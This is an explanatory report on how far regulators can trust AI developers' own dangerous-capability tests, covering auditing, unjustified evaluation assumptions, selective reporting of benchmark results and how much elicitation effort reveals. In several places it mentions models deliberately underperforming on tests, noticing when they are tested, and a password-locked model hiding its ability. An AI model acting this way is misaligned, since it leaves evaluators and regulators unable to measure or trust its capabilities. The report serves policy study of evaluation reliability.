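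Advocates of auditing give two reasons why a company's assessment of itself tends to fall short. First, the company wants to release its product quickly, so it may have a motive to reach the convenient answer, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Second, the company may fail to see a danger, because close-knit teams suppress doubts and no company employs every kind of expert. Honest companies have this second problem too, so penalties for false statements can't fix it. This makes the case for auditing stronger than one based only on distrust of companies.

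Could companies fix the problem by publishing more? Brundage and colleagues think not, because some details ought to stay secret and others take an expert to interpret. They also expect public information to become a poorer guide over time:

- Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers.
- They may publish less about the risks, so as not to help criminals and hostile states.
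- As systems grow more complicated, an outsider will learn less about how they work from what they produce.
- More capable models may be more likely to underperform on purpose.

Access to a company's computing records might also let an auditor find out whether the company ran a test that its report doesn't mention, which readers can't tell from the report alone.

Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers when they need to, under strict contracts. In AI, government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues add that a careful developer currently pays for its precautions, while a careless one can make the same claims for less money. If audits let customers tell the two apart, they argue, the careful developer gains an advantage.

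Much of the reply is in the same paper. The two highest of its four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. At lower levels, the auditor has to take more on trust. Audits cost money and can turn into box-ticking. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. And because companies change their systems constantly, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. For now, then, Brundage and colleagues give a regulator better reasons to doubt unaudited reports than to rely on audited ones.

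### No test can rule the danger out yet

The other three views assume that someone honest and well informed enough could establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt this for the most capable systems. *Declare and Justify*, their paper proposing that developers list the assumptions behind their tests, is mostly about what those assumptions are and how few of them anyone can currently defend.

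It begins with the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't do them, the evaluators infer that it is safe to release. That inference depends on three assumptions.

The evaluators must have thought of every route to harm. For misuse, they need only find every route that an attacker would find. This may be possible with help from experts, though it gets difficult when the attacker is a well-funded state. For a model that acts on its own, the evaluators also have to anticipate routes that no human would notice.

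The proxy tasks must be necessary steps towards the harmful ones. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators who know the subject well might be able to show this for human attackers. They don't see how to show it for an AI system, which might reach the same end without using the tested skill.

The evaluators must also have elicited enough of the model's ability. As the last section explained, they may be able to show this when the concern is misuse, but not when it is a model acting on its own.

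Developers also use tests to look ahead. They search today's model for precursor abilities, meaning abilities that a model should gain before it becomes dangerous, and plan to stop or add protections when those appear. Barnett and Thiergart count seven further assumptions behind this plan:

| What has to be true | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have foreseen every way in which the next models could cause harm | Perhaps eventually for misuse; not for AI acting on its own |
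| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| No model becomes dangerous without gaining the precursor abilities first | Not at present |
| Evaluators elicit the precursor abilities adequately | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for evaluators to react | No, because nobody can predict its size or be sure that it exists |
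| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms | Possibly, if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

A chain of assumptions is weaker than it looks. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the seven assumptions, and they are independent, it should be only 48% sure that all of them hold. To be 95% sure of all seven, it would have to be more than 99% sure of each. In practice the assumptions aren't independent, because one misunderstanding about how models learn could undermine several at once. A developer that is 90% sure of each would therefore be somewhere between 48% and 90% sure of them all, which is still a poor basis for a decision about catastrophic risk.

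Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that regulation relying on evaluations should halt development when the tests reveal unacceptable danger, and also when the developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". Given their verdicts in the table, a regulator that applied this rule strictly today would have to stop work on any system it considered high-risk. They still think developers should keep testing, because tests reveal useful things about a model, but they object to treating a negative result as proof of safety when the assumptions behind it haven't been justified.

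Failing an easy test can still clear a weak model, but strong models now pass these tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Testing has also become harder in other ways since Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and this now hampers safety testing in practice. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to run their safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to check both the evaluator and the model.

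### Acting as if the capability were there

The most practical reply to this argument is that a developer can assume a capability is present and take precautions, instead of having to rule it out. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced after internal tests that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical, with the stronger protections described above. Anthropic had similarly added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

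This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about misuse through a company's own service, and it doesn't require a halt. But the regulator now has to ask whether the safeguards work, and the evidence for that also comes from the developer's own tests. Filters on a public service also don't help much if a thief copies the model, or if the model acts on its own inside the company. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers themselves accept that some systems may be too dangerous even to create. Precautions at release come too late for those systems.

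A halt would delay useful medicine and science along with the dangers, a drawback *Declare and Justify* doesn't try to weigh. Bommasani and colleagues cite the risk that early measures based on thin evidence will prove ineffective or unnecessary. How much these drawbacks should count depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, which test scores alone won't establish.

### Where the views overlap

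The four camps overlap. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was a lead writer of the California report, a co-author of the STREAM standard and a contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing*. ARI supports its argument that SB 53 needs independent verification by quoting the California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". They also worried that the public might mistake pre-release test results for assurances of safety.

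The proposals also depend on one another. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues ask for one. McCaslin and colleagues rely on independent bodies to vouch for details too sensitive to publish. Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review developers' justifications, and one of their ten assumptions is defensible only if companies report honestly.

A developer's own report can support the sceptical view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in a change log entry of September 9 that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerned OpenAI's tests of the model's tendencies, but it applies at least as well to tests of its capabilities.

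Nobody in this debate gives much reason to doubt a developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model. They disagree about how much to trust reassuring results, and about what a regulator should do while it can't verify them. Supporters of disclosure would generally let the model go on sale and watch closely for trouble, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would make the developer wait.

### The facts that would settle it

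Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits, but much of it is about facts. In the earlier invented example, an honestly reported negative result from a good test lowered the regulator's estimate from 30% to 4%. Whether a real regulator should end up near 4% or near 30% depends on five questions.

If developers leave out very little, 4% is about right and the regulator can rely mainly on what they disclose, but if they report only the most reassuring of several results, the regulator needs some record of every test.

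How much a regulator can infer from a negative result depends partly on how much better prompts, tools and training would raise the score. If they would add little, an ordinary test is nearly as good as an excellent one. If they would add a lot, a negative result from a test run with modest effort should hardly change the regulator's view. A reporting standard would at least let the regulator see how much effort the developer made.

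If a model holds back on capability tests well enough to avoid detection, the developer's honesty makes no difference, and an auditor who ran the same tests would learn no more than the developer did. Somebody would have to examine the model's internals or its training.

**Do the results apply to the model in use?** Even the 4% figure holds only if the public gets the model the developer tested. If customers receive a later version, or give the model better tools and more computing time, an accurate report may describe a system that nobody is using.

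Giving outside auditors access is worth the trouble and expense if they find what developers miss. But their approval adds hardly anything to the developer's own word if they have too little time or access, or depend on the developer for their fees.

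## Selective reporting: what developers leave out

A developer chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how to score the answers, which runs to count, what to compare the scores with, and whether and when to publish anything. Reporting becomes selective when the results influence these choices. A developer that makes them before seeing any results may choose badly, but it isn't reporting selectively. When reporting is selective, a regulator sees reassuring results more often than worrying ones, as in the earlier example with five setups.

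Readers can often tell that a report lacks something. They can rarely tell whether the developer left it out because of what it showed.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped write. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was presumably worse. STREAM came out after the reports, so the developers couldn't have written them to meet it.

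For most of the benchmarks, two of the three researchers separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Only one made the first pass on Gemini's report. All three then met to settle disagreements, and voted in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

One measure of best current practice is the highest mark that any benchmark in any of the reports earned on each criterion. By this generous measure, the developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully, and none met the other seven.

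No single report came close to meeting 16 criteria. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one benchmark, and Google at most 5 of 19 (the totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some benchmarks). OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Each company left out information that another published. For example, all three used some form of the same virology test, but Google gave margins of error without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without margins of error.

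The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A private test is hard to interpret without a sample question. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

The most serious omission for a regulator is probably the developer's failure to say which results would have changed its conclusion. A developer that doesn't commit to this in advance can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but not how it would combine them into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that such a judgment is hard to specify in advance, so they ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest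 more risk than expected, which the developer could later revise.

### Formats, scoring rules and comparisons

The virology test also shows how much the format can matter. SecureBio designed the test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI had models pick the single correct answer from several, and both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

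In OpenAI's report, o3 appeared no better than o1 at this kind of work, but its score on the harder version of the test was about a quarter higher. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish between strong models. Regulators who rely on comparisons with older models, the lightest kind of assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, could therefore be reassured by a tie on a test that couldn't have shown a difference.

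OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden anything here. It named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But the report lacked a warning about what the easier format might miss.

A change of scoring rule can have an even larger effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. DeepMind made the correction itself, even though the higher score was less flattering, but anyone who had read only the first figure would have thought the model much less capable.

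The choice of comparison matters too. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Even so, comparing Gemini with experts gives quite a different impression of its abilities than comparing it only with earlier models.

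Comparisons between companies remain difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Conclusions that the results don't support

A harsher criticism of the 2025 reports is that the published results mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI gave o3's scores on four biology tests. It noted that one test was nearing saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but couldn't yet do so. It didn't explain what scores would have led it to conclude that they could.

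Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because, it said, the model couldn't yet help consistently or completely with the key stages of an attack. It published only the six scores above as evidence. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In its later Claude 4 report, Anthropic noted that the new models scored below the threshold on this benchmark but didn't mention the earlier warning.

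The companies' conclusions may still have been right. Good answers to written questions don't show that a novice could do the laboratory work, and Google mentioned that it had also done open-ended testing. But readers can't check these conclusions where they rest on unpublished evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described the pressure on the people who judge its models' capabilities. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as writing that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different verdict could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, which presumably eased the pressure but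 also means that less now depends on the verdict.

That same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating should have triggered further safeguards against the model acting on its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only if the model can also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI decided the safeguards weren't required based on a negative result from a test of unknown sensitivity.

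xAI's case is blunter, though it concerns a tendency and not a capability. In August 2025 the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the rule didn't apply to coding models. It did at least publish the figure.

### Picking the best of 27

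Outsiders can almost never count the safety tests that a developer ran but didn't publish. They have been able to count something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a high score is good publicity, so developers have an incentive to look more capable on Chatbot Arena.

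When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it had entered a version tuned for conversation in the Arena leaderboard, different from the one people could download. The site's operator, LMArena, said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, below several older models from rival companies, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

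Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". He also said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Both remarks appear in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

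The private testing of Llama 4 was part of a wider practice. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena data from January to March 2025 and found that developers could test several unreleased variants in private without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

This inflates scores even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score $\hat\beta_k$ contains some luck, since it depends on who happened to vote. The highest of $N$ scores has probably had more than its share:

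$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

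A developer that picks the best of several scores exploits the margin of error. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objects that the identical copies' scores were within that margin, which was about 21 points either way. But if these are the usual 95% margins, choosing the best of 27 identical copies would add about 21 points on average through luck alone.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer can raise its score by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best. The researchers' experiment is better evidence than their simulation, which gives two figures that don't fit together, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. LMArena puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. It also says that any developer may test variants privately,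 and that finding the best one is a legitimate use of the site. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. Willison thinks LMArena's reply misses the main point, which is that the public never sees the scores of the withdrawn variants.

This evidence shows that large developers try many versions and publish the best score when they have something to gain and the rules allow it, but it doesn't prove that any company selects among its weapons tests. On a weapons test, the gain would come from publishing the lowest score. LMArena relies on continued voting after a model's release to correct scores, but nobody keeps voting on a biology test. McCaslin and colleagues mention that some developers already select versions in safety reports by giving results only for a model with its safeguards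 switched on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around them.

### Reports that come late or not at all

California requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, but many models around the world are released without any such report. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch day, and no safety disclosure at all for 813.

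The companies may have tested some of these models privately. Chinese rules require security assessments before release, but no binding national rule addresses dangers such as biological weapons, so a private assessment need not have covered them.

The problem isn't confined to China. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, experts graded nine companies on how they assess the risks of their leading models:

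| Developer and model | Grade for risk assessment | Biological and chemical risk tests | Cyber risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Reported | Reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Reported | Reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Reported | Reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Reported | Reported |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | F | No details | Only a benchmark score |
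| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Z.ai's reporting on GLM 5 illustrates the incentives. The company said the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software, but it did not include the score in any risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 was.

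As with missing uplift studies, a company that reports nothing here may simply have run no tests. The index's graders couldn't check this because they relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

Companies that normally publish reports can also leave gaps. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so the Midas Project asked whether it had run any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the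 updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used that model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's results. However, some of the increase in score may have come from the Deep Think mode itself, since the 31.1% was for Gemini 3 Pro without it.

A developer can also publish a report on time but leave out part of it. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleging that OpenAI released its Astra models in September 2026 without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. No court or regulator had ruled on the allegation when the article appeared.

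Reports tied to a release can also miss how a company uses its internal models between releases, for example to run AI research, so Charnock and colleagues recommend regular public reports instead.

### What has improved since 2025

Meta has changed the most. It said in 2025 that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber dangers, but published no results. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark has long chapters on both. Meta also tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing. It concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. It rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta's decision to publish the high-risk finding suggests that it wasn't only trying to reassure people.

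OpenAI now gives more of the context that Reed and colleagues found missing from some of the 2025 reports. For GPT-5.5, it reported the number of questions in several of the biology tests and the number of PhD-level experts who provided the human scores. It also judged the model against numerical thresholds set in advance for some of the tests most relevant to its highest risk level. Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed.

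Progress is uneven, though. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that xAI had published no data on whether its model could do AI research. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review, although Google cited early results from an outside laboratory's trial. The index also grades companies on things other than reporting, such as outside testing and rewards for finding flaws, so its grades don't show how many STREAM criteria the newer reports would meet.

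### Leaving things out for security

Some omissions protect the public. A question from a biological weapons test might contain information an attacker could use, and publishing a whole test lets future models train on the answers. Companies may also withhold their elicitation methods because these are commercially valuable, which is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator.

Reed and colleagues gave credit for details withheld on security grounds if an independent body had vouched for them. They also think a company could usually publish one sample question with the most sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study.

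Security concerns don't explain most of the gaps described above. The human scores missing from Google's report were already in published papers, and an attacker learns nothing useful from a margin of error or the number of attempts. A company can also say that it ran a test and is withholding the score, so the regulator at least knows what to ask for.

A regulator can compare a developer's successive reports to see whether omissions depend on the results. If the company withholds the same details regardless of the scores, it is probably following a policy. If it publishes human experts' scores while its models are behind but drops them once the models catch up, security is a poor explanation for the omission, and the regulator should ask for the missing figures.

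## Elicitation: how much effort goes into finding a capability

A developer can publish every result and still mislead a regulator if it put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a test less sensitive, so a model's failure on the test is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

### What testers can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may misread a question, or answer immediately when it would do better to work through the problem first. Testers can reword the question, add worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step.

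Developers can also let the model try a task more than once. If it succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65%. But a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also scores 10%, and extra attempts won't raise its score.

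Tools matter because they let a model check its work. A model that can run code can test its program and use the error messages to fix mistakes, rather than having to guess whether the program works. On long tasks, the record of the model's work eventually grows longer than the model can process at once. The model then has to stop unless the scaffold replaces the older parts of the record with a summary.

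Testers usually measure computing time in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With more tokens, a model can plan, explore and recover from mistakes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that could not start it.

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on examples of the task. A general-purpose model may have the relevant knowledge without having learned to apply it to that kind of task. Mahran describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability.

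A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge whether or not it could answer the questions correctly. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping a version with reduced safety restrictions for testing, because even attackers with few resources can currently get past such restrictions.

Some failures result from errors in the test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by reading the records of runs that had gone surprisingly badly, and then corrected the scores.

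### How much scores rise

Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023 about how much a finished model can improve without retraining. In 2024, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published work on how much scaffolds and elicitation effort can change a score. But models of that period often lost track of long tasks, so a bigger token budget rarely helped them much.

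A larger token budget often helps newer models a lot. In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. Every model used the same simple scaffold and could revise its answer after submitting it. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

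| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

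The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software benchmarks already had generous budgets, which may have left little to gain. The most interesting exception is HealthBench, where models hardly improved with about 600 times the usual budget. AISI thinks computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

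Models can check their work on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped every run at 10 million could have truthfully reported that no model had completed the attack.

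A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The most harmful attacks are presumably among the longer tasks, so a low limit is most likely to hide the abilities a regulator cares about.

Some models stop before using their full budget. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model that anyone can download, on 21 tasks that involve exploiting known software flaws. It could take up to 2,000 steps on each task, but it usually stopped long before that, and scored 32.4%. When the scaffold prompted it to continue and managed its memory better, it scored 67.0% within the same step limit and without further training.

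More effort doesn't always reveal more capability. METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, would draw better performance from those models than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Neither made a statistically significant difference. Raising one model's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens also barely changed the result. This fits the software rows in the table, since METR also started from a large budget. AISI found that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the benefit may come below METR's starting budget.

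None of these studies compares a developer's score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same test. They show how much a score can change, but a regulator can't infer from them how far a particular developer's score falls short.

### No test shows that elicitation is complete

If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If the score has levelled off, they may have reached the limit of the model's ability, or only the limit of their setup. A time limit, a scaffold that loses important information, or a model that quits early can all make the score level off. MiMo's original runs would have gained little from a higher step limit, because the model was quitting before it reached the existing one.

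In hacking tests, the score may not level off within any budget the testers can afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau. Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 15 points takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. If costs rise in proportion, a $10 run becomes a $320 run.

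An attacker with one valuable target could easily pay $320 for a run. A tester who runs each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite five times would pay about $114,000 at that rate, instead of $3,550 at $10 per run. Even honest testers therefore have a financial reason to stop sooner than a determined attacker would.

Developers can't test a model with techniques that nobody has invented yet. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release, so an ability that nobody could elicit at launch may become accessible months later. Even a very thorough search could also miss an ability if the model deliberately underperforms.

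Outside evaluators have to trust developers for some of this information. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. For GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. It was sensible to ask these questions, but OpenAI's answers are also self-reported.

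### Deciding when to stop

Developers still have to limit how much effort they put into elicitation. The Forum advises matching what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. An amateur might use ordinary tools and well-known tricks for getting around refusals, while a more sophisticated group might remove the safety training entirely.

Developers then have to specify what resources these attackers have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on this point. The framework tied its elicitation effort to attackers' resources and named several techniques, but described those resources in too little detail.

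The EU's Code of Practice contains a definition that could help, though it was written for security purposes. It defines an outside attack by a non-state group as involving the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, several months of work and a budget of up to €1 million. If such a group spent a tenth of its budget on model runs at $10 each, it could afford roughly 10,000 runs.

Another approach is to plot the score against the effort and see where it flattens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds in 10% of its $10 runs has a cost per success of $100. As the budget per run increases, this cost should fall at first, because more runs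 succeed, and then rise as the extra tokens go into runs that fail anyway. The lowest point shows what an efficient attacker would have to pay per success. It doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, because the model may still solve more tasks with a bigger budget, at a higher cost per success.

A developer can also add a safety margin to the score. The measured gains point to a margin close to zero for a test like HealthBench, but perhaps a sevenfold increase in task length for a hacking test run at 2.5 million tokens. The Forum suggests that for a modest upgrade, a developer may be able to estimate the margin from what elicitation added to earlier models. Relying on this is risky, because AISI found that newer models tend to gain more from extra computing time than older ones did, so a margin based on last year's model may be too narrow for this year's.

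Fine-tuning a model on tasks similar to the dangerous one is a more direct way to find out whether the model can do it. The training may also teach the model something new, so the result may not reflect what the original model could do. This matters little if the model is available for download or an attacker might steal it, because the attacker could do the same training. It matters more if people can use the model only through a company's service that doesn't let them train it.

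### The European standard and what developers report

The Code turns several of these ideas into commitments. Appendix 3.2, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, calls for elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and must test the model with tools and scaffolds like those it will have in actual use.

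Appendix 3.4 covers the resources for this work. Evaluation teams should have:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores artificially
- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods

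The 20 days are an example, so a company could defend a shorter period. The Code also exempts the quick tests that companies run at intervals during a model's development. Its standard applies to the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before putting the model on the market.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports with Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described flexible token limits, prompts it had revised after studying failures, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Google reported between 10 and 50 attempts at each hacking task for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reported 12 attempts for GPT-5. According to the Institute's summary, OpenAI also said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but it didn't specify which tests had used which. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't mention elicitation.

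Those five companies may have done such work without reporting it. Meta's reporting has since improved, and McFadyen and colleagues cite its 2026 report on Muse Spark among the evidence that extra computing time raises scores on hacking tasks.

Even the better reports describe far less effort than the Code's hypothetical attackers could afford. Fifty attempts at $10 each would cost $500, while those attackers could afford 10,000 runs. Stopping at fifty isn't necessarily negligent, since most of the 10,000 runs might add nothing, but the developer should be able to show why it expected that.

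### Testing harder than an attacker could

Developers can reply that a test with maximum elicitation exaggerates the danger, because the testers have help that no attacker would get. In the AISI experiment, for example, McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers per task, and on most benchmarks they counted the task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, revising its answers doubled the model's average score when it was told whether each one was correct, but raised the score by only 39% when it wasn't. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

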